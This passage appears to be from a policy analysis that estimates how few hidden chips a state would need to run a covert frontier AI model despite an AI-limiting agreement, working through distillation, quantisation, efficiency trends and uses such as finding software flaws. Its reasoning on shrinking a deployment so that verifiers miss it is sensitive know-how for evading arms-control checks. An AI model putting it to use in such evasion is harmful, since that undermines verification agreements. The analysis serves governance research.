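All the minimum footprints so far are for weights held in the chips' fast memory. An operator can instead leave the weights in cheaper storage and fetch the parts needed for each token. Almost any computer can run almost any model this way if speed doesn't matter.

*Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a free program can run GLM-5.2, slowly, on a computer with only 25 GB of memory. The 1.5 TB in the title is the size of the original 16-bit weights, but the program uses a 4-bit version of about 370 GB. According to Sleeping Robots' *Running a 744B Model on Strix Halo with Colibri*, the 9.9 GB of weights that every token needs stay in memory, while the 19,456 experts stay on the drive. Each new token requires about 11 GB of experts.

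A drive that reads 1 GB per second therefore takes about 11 seconds per token, unless some of the experts are already in memory. The computer writes fewer than 8,000 tokens a day, and an agent in the worked example produces that many in under three minutes. Matching 10,000 of those agents would take about 5.5 million such computers. If each drew 100 watts, together they would use 550 MW, compared with 1.7 MW for the H100s.

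Faster hardware helps, but not enough. Willison (2026) reports that a hobbyist ran a model with 397 billion parameters on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second. Batching is less useful than on AI chips. If a thousand agents shared the computer with the 1 GB/s drive, each pass would need nearly every expert and take over six minutes. The computer could produce almost 3 tokens per second in total, but each agent would wait two days for a 500-token reply.

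Ordinary server memory is a more serious option. Suppose a server with no AI chips holds the 4-bit teacher in memory that can be read at 500 GB per second. A single agent needs about 50 GB of weights per token, so it gets at most 10 tokens per second. With 64 agents, the server has to read nearly all 1,000 GB of weights in each pass, and the total rises only to about 32 tokens per second, compared with 16,000 for the group of 32 H100s.

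One such server could be very hard for a verifier to find, and a state could use it to ask its best model a few difficult questions. Scaling it up makes little sense, since 500 of these servers would do the work of 32 H100s. Offloading makes ordinary computers usable, which greatly increases the number of machines a state can hide, but each does so little work that the product in the comparison *D* > *H* × *w* stays small.

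### Which techniques combine

Quantisation and compact caches work particularly well together, because both free the same memory. The table returns to the case in which 10,000 teacher agents each work with 250,000 tokens, served by groups of 32 H100s:

| Weights | Cache per agent | Agents per group | H100s for 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 15 GB | 37 | about 8,600 |
| 4 bits | 15 GB | 104 | about 3,100 |
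| 4 bits | 7.5 GB | 208 | about 1,600 |
| 4 bits | 0.22 GB | 320 | about 1,000 |

The third row halves the cache through quantisation, and the fourth uses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's cache size of 890 bytes per token. Memory would then allow about 7,000 agents per group, so the assumed speed of 500 tokens per second per chip becomes the limit. A model with 2 trillion parameters might need a larger cache than DeepSeek's, but one four times as large would still fit.

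That assumed rate should also rise. With 4-bit weights and the compact cache, a pass reads about 1,070 GB, down from 2,480 GB in the original example, even though each agent has ten times as much text. At the reading speed Erdil assumes, each agent gets about 74 tokens per second without drafting, up from 32.

Actual performance can fall far short of this arithmetic. The largest DeepSeek-V4 model has 4-bit experts and, at a million tokens, a cache one-tenth the size of its predecessor's. Yet in Artificial Analysis's test, each H200 running this model served only 1.4 coding agents, compared with 57.5 for each GB300. The techniques reduce what the chips have to store and read, but using those savings to serve more agents requires large groups of chips and software written for them.

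Combining the techniques doesn't seem to lower quality much further. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) used 4 bits for both weights and arithmetic in a hybrid model with 27 billion parameters. The 4-bit model solved 26 of 30 competition problems in each of four runs, about as many as the original. The test doesn't cover long agent tasks, where Jang's team found hidden damage.

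The savings from quantising weights overlap with those from distillation. Storing the 10-billion-parameter student in 4 bits raises the number of agents per H100 only from 46 to 50. Small models also tend to lose more accuracy than large ones when quantised. If a state wants to save memory, Liu's results favour quantising a larger model over using a smaller one at full precision.

A compact cache helps the student far more. Fitting 100 student agents on one H100 leaves 0.7 GB for each, enough for about 12,000 tokens at DeepSeek-V3's cache size or nearly 800,000 at 890 bytes per token. The chip would have to generate 5,000 tokens per second in total, less than a tenth of what its arithmetic throughput could support for a model this small. At 100 agents per chip, 10,000 student agents would need about 100 H100s, or roughly 170 kW.

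## How fast the hardware requirement is falling

Models, software and chips keep improving, so a state that can't hide a deployment this year may be able to hide the same one later. Published estimates of the rate of improvement range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. They differ so much mainly because they measure different things, only some of which reduce the number of chips a covert deployment needs.

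### The price of reaching a given score

Most of the evidence is about prices, because companies publish what they charge but rarely how many chips they use. In 2025 Epoch AI identified the cheapest model at each date that reached a given score on each of six benchmarks. The price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50.

One of these series starts from GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 beat that score at $0.12 per million tokens. Phi 4 has 15 billion parameters and Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion, so much of the price drop probably came from running a far smaller model. But GPT-4 scored only 33% on an exam where guessing earns 25%, so beating its score doesn't show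 that a model matches GPT-4 at other tasks.

The 2025 estimate left out reasoning models, which write so much more text that their price per token is misleading. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) updates the estimate by measuring the cost of reaching a given score instead. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, it finds that this cost has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

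Some costs have fallen much faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond with OpenAI's o3 cost 30 cents per question in January 2025. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the cost at $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later, a 725-fold decline. Luna's list price is $6 per million output tokens, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), so $0.0004 buys fewer than 70 output tokens. Luna must therefore have answered with almost no written reasoning, whereas o3 reasons at length before it answers. Using fewer tokens helps a covert deployment as much as using cheaper ones, but an agent that has to read files and write code can't shorten its work nearly as much as a model choosing between four answers.

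### What remains without cheaper chips and thinner margins

A state with a hidden stock of H100s gains nothing when sellers cut their margins or chips get cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these effects from the other causes of falling prices. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price, using prices from April 2024 to October 2025, and tracked the models that improved on earlier ones in score or cost. The cost of reaching a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 12-fold on competition mathematics.

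They then looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and serve, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. On both tests, their cost fell a little under 5-fold a year. Hardware of a given performance gets about 30% cheaper each year, and dividing out that decline leaves a roughly threefold annual improvement.

Threefold a year is the most useful of these figures for counting H100s, but it is uncertain. On GPQA Diamond, the 90% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year, which compounds to between 2.4-fold and 46-fold over two years. The evidence is weakest for the kind of work agents do. On a test of real software engineering, with only 13 data points even when closed models are included, the confidence interval includes no improvement. The threefold figure also describes the best open models. Across all open models, the hardware-adjusted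 cost of a given GPQA Diamond score did not clearly fall, so a covert developer has to keep up with good engineers to benefit.

The rate also depends heavily on the model's capability. Costs fell 31-fold a year at the highest GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold at the lowest, before any adjustment for hardware. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers may rely more on distillation or mixture-of-experts designs for more capable models. If so, the operators of a covert model at a new level of capability might find large savings soon after training and smaller ones later.

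Changes in profit margins could distort the price trend, though there is little direct evidence that they explain much of it. Epoch AI found no clear sign of shrinking margins in its 2025 data. Gundlach's team found one sudden price drop among closed models of middling ability that did not occur among open models, and suspects that competition caused it.

### The part that comes from new models

Inference prices fall mostly because companies release new models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the price of inference at a fixed quality fell 71% a year, or 3.4-fold, up to October 2026. The price of models already on sale fell only 14% a year. When weighted by usage, it rose about 11%, because two popular models ended promotional discounts.

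A state with a single covert model is in a similar position to the owner of one of those older models. Unless it makes new models, it gets only the savings from better software and newer chips. These may be larger than 14%, since a seller can cut its costs without lowering its price, and Nvidia achieved a 2.7-fold gain on the same GB300s in only six months. To get the remaining savings, the state has to train its own student models.

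Other measures of price give slower rates. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, calculates that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, or fall 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. Because the models in each tier have improved over time, these rates understate the fall in price at fixed performance. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusts 21,024 posted prices for quality and finds a fall of about 2.1-fold a year. This estimate is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those that developers may have trained on changed the annual rate by two-thirds, although it barely changed the ranking of the models.

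### Capability per parameter

Prices say little about the minimum footprint, which depends on how much memory the weights take up. A group at Tsinghua University addressed this more directly in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). They define a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to do equally well, divided by the number it actually has. A model with 10 billion parameters that matches a reference model with 20 billion has a density of 2. For the best models at each date, the group fitted

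ln(density) = *A* × time + *B*,

where *A* and *B* are constants. The fit used 29 open models and found that density doubled about every 3.3 months, as *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) recounts. That is 12-fold a year. If the trend applied to the 2-trillion-parameter teacher, a model with about 160 billion parameters would match it after a year and one with 13 billion after two. The step from GPT-4 to Phi 4 fits the trend well: a 120-fold reduction in 21 months means a halving every three.

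The group writes that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute capability, so the law describes relative performance on common benchmarks. Li tested factual recall and found almost no improvement at a given model size, and attributes the gains in reasoning to better use of the parameters that handle language and procedures. The law therefore applies to a student model's reasoning and hardly at all to its factual recall. It also doesn't cover caches, which take up most of the memory when a group of chips serves many agents.

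### Energy per prompt

Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) reports that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier. This figure includes the energy used by the AI chips as well as the rest of the server, idle machines and the data centre's overhead.

The 33-fold annual fall is in the energy used by the median prompt, not by a fixed task, so it doesn't show that the million-agent deployment of the teacher would shrink from 166 MW to 5 MW in one year. If Google answers more prompts with small models, or if users ask shorter questions, the median falls even though a difficult task requires as much energy as before. An agent also does far more work than answering a single prompt. In the worked example, each teacher agent draws 166 watts continuously, so every five seconds it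 uses as much energy as the median Gemini prompt.

### The delay before a model runs on a consumer chip

Epoch AI also measured progress as a delay. In August 2025 it compared the best models in the world with the best ones that fit on a single gaming chip, and calculated how far behind the smaller models were:

| Measure | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
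| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (people compare two answers) | 12.4 months |

The delay is longest on the one measure based on people's preferences. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be somewhat longer than the test scores suggest.

The chip, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost under $2,500 and has 32 GB of memory. Epoch AI assumed 4-bit weights, a cache of about 7 GB for 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for other software, which leaves room for a model with about 40 billion parameters. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens would need about 16 GB of cache, which would lower the limit to about 25 billion parameters. In both cases, the chip has room for only one agent's cache. The delay therefore indicates when a state could run its model on a machine that verifiers have almost no chance of finding, but running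 10,000 agents would still take roughly 10,000 such machines.

More recent measurements concern open-weight models of any size, many of which need data-centre hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts their delay at about three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI measured an average delay of four months for January to May 2026. Public tests make the delay look shorter than it is. *How far behind are open models?* finds a delay of 4 to 6 months on nine benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on eight with private questions.

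By mid-2026 the consumer chip may have fallen further behind closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) finds that GLM-5.2, the Chinese model with 744 billion parameters, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, predicts that a model of GLM-5.2's ability will run on one RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months. The consumer chip would then be about 21 months behind the closed model, well above the 6 to 12 months measured in 2025. The 18 months is one practitioner's forecast, but it isn't pessimistic, since shrinking 744 billion parameters to 40 billion would take 14 months at the rate of the densing law.

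### How long a covert developer would have to wait

The first model to reach a new level of capability is usually the most expensive way to get it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) imagines a task that at first costs $50,000 and, at a tenfold annual reduction, costs $500 two years later. A covert developer is in the position of the first buyer. It can put a small number of agents to work at once, but it may have to wait before it can hide a large number. The wait is

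years = log(chips needed now ÷ chips the state can hide) ÷ log(annual improvement).

A million teacher agents need about 100,000 H100s. The table gives the wait for a state that can hide a tenth or a hundredth of that number:

| Annual improvement | Source of the rate | Wait if the state can hide 10,000 chips | Wait if it can hide 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 5.4 years | 10.7 years |
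| 3.2-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, central estimate | 2.0 years | 3.9 years |
| 6.8-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, high end | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 13-fold | Roodman, including cheaper chips and margins | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |

The state could move faster than the public data suggest, because it already has the teacher model. Part of the delay in those data is the time other companies need to build a model as good as the leader's. A company that owns the leading model can release a cheaper one sooner. OpenAI released Luna eleven weeks after its flagship GPT-5.5, at a fifth of the price per token. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* reports that Luna beat GPT-5.5 on 9 of the 23 benchmarks reported for both and lost on the other 14. Luna won on 7 of 10 tests of agentic and professional work, but it scored 41.3% to GPT-5.5's 81.5% on a test of recall from long texts, which is a serious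 weakness in an agent. Whether or not OpenAI distilled Luna from GPT-5.5, eleven weeks is probably a better estimate of how long a covert developer would wait for a cheaper, less consistent model than the delay between rival companies.

An agreement could also lengthen the wait. All these trends come from years when companies constantly trained new models and published many of their methods. If the agreement stops most large training runs, fewer new models will appear, and a covert developer will have less public research to copy. It will have to find more of the improvements itself, with a smaller staff and fewer chips for experiments.

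A state that wants to run its covert model on less hardware would do better to wait for efficiency to improve than to do more secret training. A developer can make a small model as good as a larger one by training it for much longer than usual. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that distillation and this overtraining together cut inference compute tenfold for every 10- to 100-fold increase in training compute. A state that struggled to hide one training run would find it harder to hide one ten times as large, and distilling the model it already has takes far less compute.

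Newer chips shorten the wait if the state can get them, but they also complicate the verifier's count. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The same number of H100-equivalents, measured by 8-bit computing power, could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before. An unchanged limit in H100-equivalents would loosen by the same factor.

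Whether two years is too long depends on how fast other countries are developing AI. If they continue at the pace of 2026, a two-year-old covert model is obsolete, since even open-weight models surpass it within months. If the agreement holds them back, it may also protect the violator's lead, leaving the covert model still the best in the world by the time the state can use it widely.

### A smaller student, step by step

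The state can calculate what a student would need instead of relying on trends. Suppose it distils the teacher into a mixture-of-experts student with 200 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active, so that the student keeps more facts than one with only 10 billion parameters in total. At 4 bits per parameter, the student's weights take up 100 GB, and it can run on as few as two H100s, which draw 3.3 kW. The teacher needs at least 16 H100s at the same precision, eight times as many.

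To serve many agents, the state uses groups of four chips. Each group has 320 GB of memory, of which 220 GB is left for caches, enough for 440 agents at 0.5 GB each. If each chip produces 5,000 tokens per second, a group produces 20,000, enough for 400 agents at 50 tokens per second. Ten thousand agents therefore need 25 groups, or 100 chips, which draw 0.17 MW. A million agents need 10,000 chips, which draw 16.6 MW.

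These numbers are one-tenth of the teacher's. Epoch AI's worldwide estimates suggest that a saving of this size is realistic. Its *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million frontier agents. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the upper limit is nearly 2 billion if the agents use cheap models. That is about 12 times the upper figure for frontier agents.

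The assumed speed is somewhat optimistic for H100s. Adjusting the throughput of DeepSeek's own service for the number of active parameters gives about 4,000 tokens per second per chip for this student, and Erdil's calculation implies about 2,000. At those rates, 10,000 agents would need 125 to 250 chips. Cache size affects the chip count even more. Half a gigabyte holds 560,000 tokens in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's compact cache but only about 8,000 in DeepSeek-V3's. If each agent needed 5 GB, a group would hold 44 agents, and 10,000 agents would need about 900 chips, nearly as many as the teacher needs.

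Now suppose that better serving software triples the speed again, to 15,000 tokens per second per chip:

| | Chips for 10,000 agents | Power | Chips for a million agents | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1,000 | 1.7 MW | 100,000 | 166 MW |
| Student | 100 | 0.17 MW | 10,000 | 16.6 MW |
| Student, three times as fast | 36 | 0.06 MW | 3,300 | 5.5 MW |

A million agents would then fit into one of the twenty sites in Scher and Thiergart's secret training run. The chips are fast enough, since 15,000 tokens per second is only 15% of an H100's nominal speed for a model this size. Memory is a tighter limit, because each group of four chips would have to hold 1,200 agents, leaving 0.18 GB of cache per agent. That is enough for about 200,000 tokens if the cache is as compact as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's, but only 3,000 with DeepSeek-V3's, which is too few for most agents.

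### Counting distillation twice

The price trend cannot be applied directly to the student's 10,000 chips. Two years of 13-fold annual reductions would leave 59 H100s to run a million agents. Each H100 would have to produce about 850,000 tokens per second, more than eight times what its arithmetic units could manage with this student even if they never waited for data.

The calculation is wrong because the price trend already includes the replacement of large models with small ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that raw price declines combine the effects of hardware, pricing, distillation and overtraining. Gundlach's threefold rate excludes hardware improvements and much of the effect of pricing, but it still includes distillation, because developers of open models distil too. An estimate for a covert deployment can start from the teacher and apply the trend,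 or start from the student and add only improvements in serving. The student's tenfold saving equals about two years of the threefold trend, and the student with faster serving equals about three.

The student model can also improve. In two years, a better one might have 3 billion active parameters instead of 10 billion, but the state would have to train it. Small models also probably can't shrink indefinitely. Epoch AI expects that below some size, models are too small for strong general agentic work no matter how developers distil them, and notes that heavily distilled models already seem more brittle.

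### Longer reasoning

All the chip counts so far are for a number of agents working at a given speed. What the state wants is finished tasks, and the hardware per task also depends on how many tokens each one takes:

chip-seconds per task = tokens per task ÷ tokens per second per chip.

If each task takes three times as many tokens, the threefold gain in serving disappears. A million agents finish a third as many tasks, so the state needs three million agents, and again 10,000 chips, to do the same work.

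Longer reasoning also uses more cache. If three times as many tokens take three times as much cache, or 1.5 GB per agent, a group of four chips running the original student holds 146 agents instead of 400. The state then needs three times as many agents and nearly three times as many chips for each, so the same work takes about eight times the hardware. That cancels most of the saving from distillation, although larger groups of chips or a more compact cache would reduce the loss.

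In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that average output length was growing 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and 5-fold for reasoning models. If fivefold growth continued alongside a threefold annual gain in serving efficiency, each task would need two-thirds more hardware every year. Zhu finds a similar effect in market prices, where the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use rose faster than token prices fell. In Gundlach's data, the total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose because developers kept testing larger models that reasoned for longer.

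However, the number of tokens needed for a task of fixed difficulty can fall. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score, according to Epoch AI. The cost fell only threefold because each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, explains part of the apparent conflict by pointing out that models use more computing partly because people give them larger tasks. A job that would take a person a week requires more reading and writing than one that takes an hour, however efficient the model is. A state that wants the same work done every year can therefore expect to need fewer chips over time. If it keeps moving on to the hardest work its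 model can do, it may need as many chips as before.

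## How much inference strategic uses would need

The work needed for a given use, *D* in the comparison *D* > *H* × *w*, varies far more than the savings from distillation or better software. The inference behind each of two discoveries that AI companies announced in September 2026 could have run on 32 H100s, given enough time, if the companies' models resembled the teacher in the worked example. Automating a large economy would take millions of chips.

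Uses also differ in whether waiting helps. A state that wants to break a cipher, improve a weapon design or find a flaw in an adversary's software needs a few answers, and its agents can stop once they have them. The total amount of work is roughly fixed, so

chips = total tokens ÷ (tokens per second per chip × seconds available).

If the state can wait twice as long, it needs half as many chips, down to the smallest group that can run the model. An intelligence service gains much less from waiting, because new material arrives every day and a team that is too small falls further behind. When a state uses inference for AI research, its economy or a robotic force, it gets ahead only by doing more than its rivals or doing it better, so its demand for inference also grows with theirs.

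### Two discoveries from 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether speeds in a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that they can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents running in parallel reached the result 88 hours after the first ones started and wrote about 130 billion tokens.

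That is 410,000 tokens per second, or 41 per agent, close to the 50 assumed for the teacher. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of its model, so any conversion to chips is only illustrative. At the example's 500 tokens per second per H100, the work takes about 820 chips for 88 hours, or 3,000 chip-days, and draws 1.4 MW. A state that could wait longer could run 320 agents instead of 10,000 on a single group of 32 H100s, which would generate the same number of tokens in 94 days while drawing 53 kW.

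The real model may well need more hardware than the teacher. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that OpenAI gave the same figure for what a customer would have paid. The share for Navier–Stokes is $6.5 million, which is consistent with the "millions of dollars" executives cited in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). That is $90 for each of the example's 72,000 chip-hours, many times the rental price of an H100. Much of the difference may be profit. But if the model needed ten times as much hardware per token as the teacher, finishing in 94 days would take 320 chips and about half a megawatt.

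A state would also need compute for attempts that fail. OpenAI tried every open Millennium Prize problem, a set of famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward, and several others. All 300 billion tokens would take the group of 32 chips about seven months. OpenAI's staff also steered the work. They began after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the problems, moved agents to Navier–Stokes when a related problem was solved, and passed the best ideas from one group of agents to another. The rumours concerned two mathematicians who had used OpenAI's products in their own research. OpenAI denies seeing their work but can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of the products improved its models. Without such hints, a state might need far more attempts.

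The related problem took much less inference. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity, can break down without any outside force. In the worked example, 100 agents take up less than a third of a group of 32 chips. OpenAI did not report how a small team would have done on Navier–Stokes, so it is unknown how much the other 9,900 agents contributed.

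The other discovery was in biology. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that about 950 agents searched a large DNA database and found a system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial mechanism behind modern gene editing. The search took 21 hours, according to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). Anthropic has not disclosed the size of its models either. If each chip ran ten agents, as with the teacher, three groups of 32 H100s could have run them all, drawing about 160 kW. One group could have done the same work in under three days.

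This case is weaker evidence of what a small deployment can discover. Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that humans gave only high-level guidance. But a researcher who had worked at the University of Copenhagen called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

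Agents may also need chips for their tools. In another Anthropic project, Claude used existing programs that design proteins and predict how they fold to design small proteins that attach to chosen targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that the company gave the models up to 12,500 H100-hours for a 48-hour session, enough to run 260 H100s throughout. The same chips could run 2,600 teacher agents. In this kind of science, these programs can easily need more hardware than the agents that operate them.

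### From a discovery to an advantage

A general method for breaking a widely used cipher would give a state power over its rivals, because ordinary computers could then use it to decrypt intercepted messages. A theorem about fluids offers no obvious power of this kind. Finding the method would take most of the computation, but a state would only have to do this once. Such a method may not exist, in which case running more agents would not help.

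Software flaws are more dependable targets, but they lose their value as developers fix them. A state that wants to be able to enter an adversary's systems at any time has to keep finding new flaws, so it needs a standing team in addition to a few early successes. A weapon design may depend on a single insight, but someone still has to build and test the weapon.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests two signs that a task will benefit from a large amount of inference: a program can check the solution, and people need a long time to find it. Code-breaking and the search for software flaws show both signs, while weapon design often shows only the second. The best uses for a small covert deployment are therefore mostly against computers and communications.

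### Standing teams

Routine intelligence work takes few chips. Suppose a service collects 10 million 2,000-token documents a day and summarizes each in 100 tokens. Its AI agents must read about 230,000 tokens and write about 12,000 every second. By the earlier estimates for the teacher model, one H100 can either read about 5,000 tokens per second or write about 500. The service needs about 70 chips, so it must run three groups of 32.

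Following leads and comparing sources takes more writing and thought. A team of 10,000 teacher agents, running on about 1,000 H100s, can work all 168 hours of the week, which is as many hours as 42,000 full-time employees work. Even if each agent achieved only a quarter as much per hour as a good analyst, the team would be equivalent to a large intelligence service.

Military planners, negotiators and cyber units could use teams of similar size. These uses depend more on the model's quality than on the number of copies, because adding agents doesn't help if they all misread an adversary's intentions in the same way.

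### Research, economies and armies

AI research is the most important borderline case, because a state could use its covert model to make a better one. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run "millions" of copies of it. In the worked example, 100,000 H100s run a million copies. If half the chips went to experiments, the state could run only 500,000 copies, and many might spend their time waiting for results.

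Inference can improve a model more directly. Ord describes a cycle in which a developer lets a model reason at great length, trains it to reach the same answers without the reasoning, and repeats the process with the improved model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way, playing millions of games against itself over 40 days and becoming far stronger than any human. Ord is unsure whether the cycle would work for language models, which might stop improving after a few rounds. If it did, a state could use hidden chips to extend its lead without repeating the original training run.

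Economic use would need far more inference. To match the working hours of 100 million full-time office workers, a state would need about 24 million agents running around the clock. Running them on the teacher model would take 2.4 million H100s and 4 GW. Distillation would reduce this to about 240,000 chips and 0.4 GW. A very large covert project might have that many chips, but it could hardly stay secret while millions of people and businesses used the model.

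A robotic force needs less inference in data centres, because each drone or vehicle can carry a chip that runs a small model. The main burden on the state is manufacturing and maintaining the machines.

The table compares these uses. Its last column assumes the student with 10 billion active parameters, which serves 100 agents per chip:

| Use | Illustrative amount of work | H100s with the teacher | H100s with the student |
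|---|---|---|---|
| A discovery like the Navier–Stokes proof | 130 billion tokens in 94 days | 32 | the student would probably fail |
| Summarising documents | 10 million a day | 96 | 8 |
| A standing team of analysts | 10,000 agents | 1,000 | 100 |
| AI research | 1 million agents, without experiments | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Office work across an economy | the hours of 100 million workers | 2.4 million | 240,000 |

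Distillation saves the most chips in uses that need the most agents. Hard discoveries need few agents, so distillation helps least with them, and a state that wants only those discoveries can run the teacher model instead of a distilled one.

### What more inference buys

These amounts are for agents working in the ordinary way, but an operator can get better results by using much more compute on each task. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the main methods: sampling many answers, letting the model reason for longer, and running larger ensembles, sometimes with an amount of compute comparable to a small training run.

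The gains can be large. The finished AlphaGo Zero network played at about the level of a human professional when it chose each move directly, with a rating of 3,055. When the same network guided a search through possible continuations, its rating was 5,185. For language models, Ord reports that ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. He suggests a rule of thumb:

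effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 100 times as much inference is worth about 25 times as much pre-training.

This is a serious objection to the idea that a few hidden chips are enough. If a covert model reaches a dangerous level only with 100 times the usual inference, chips that could run a million agents at the usual level could run only 10,000 at the dangerous one. The model would then be worth much less than its benchmark scores suggest. Ord makes the same point about stolen models, arguing that the thief saves the cost of training but still has to pay for inference, which may be the larger expense.

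But Ord also points out that an operator can choose which tasks get the extra inference. It could spend 100,000 times the usual amount on a few important questions without spending any more on the rest. His simplified formula for the computing a model uses over its lifetime shows why this is affordable:

total computing ≈ *N* × *D*ₜ + post-training + *d* × *N* × *I*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D*ₜ the number of training tokens, *d* the number of questions and *I* the number of tokens per answer. For a model at the level of GPT-4, Ord puts *D*ₜ at roughly 10 trillion. If the state asks one question, the answer can run to trillions of tokens before it noticeably affects the total. OpenAI's agents wrote 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, just over 1% of the training tokens in Ord's example.

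The main limit is that many methods eventually stop benefiting from more inference. In early 2025, Ord thought a model like GPT-4 could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference. He also noted that developers were raising the limit quickly, and OpenAI's 10,000 cooperating agents fit that trend. Extra inference therefore makes a small deployment more useful for a few hard questions, but for work in large volumes it raises the number of chips the state has to hide.

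### Efficiency also helps rivals

When AI becomes more efficient, other developers usually benefit along with a covert one. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the developers with the most computing power move ahead again.

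The same reasoning applies to inference. Suppose a state has 1,000 hidden H100s and its rival has a million declared ones. With the teacher model, the state can run 10,000 agents and its rival can run 10 million. If both become ten times as efficient, the state can run 100,000 and its rival 100 million. The state can now do things it couldn't before, but its rival still has a thousand times as many agents.

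Which effect matters more depends on the use. If a state needs a fixed amount of work, such as one answer to one problem, the access effect is decisive, because a rival's millions of agents don't make the answer less correct. In a contest, relative advantage matters more. Pilz and colleagues give algorithmic trading and lawsuits as examples of contests where a small lead over an opponent can bring a disproportionate reward. Economic and military competition often work similarly.

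A rival with more chips can also use them for defence, by finding and repairing flaws in its own software before an attacker with a smaller deployment finds them. Pilz and colleagues expect this to help even when the attacker's model is just as good, because the defender can run more copies or faster ones. They warn that it may not work in fields that favour the attacker, such as biotechnology, where a better model may not find a cure for a harmful agent designed with a weaker one.

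Their argument has an important exception for tasks with a performance ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further efficiency gains barely improve the leaders' performance while others catch up. An agreement that caps the capability of AI models creates a similar ceiling for every state that obeys it. Those states still benefit from cheaper inference, but only a violator can turn better algorithms into more capable models. The performance effect, which normally protects the developers with the most chips, then benefits the violator.

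### The dispute over *AI 2040*

These arguments came together in the debate over *AI 2040*, a scenario and policy proposal that the American nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In its Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. They make AI research public and put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both sides can audit. The permitted models keep improving, and companies in many countries can use them.

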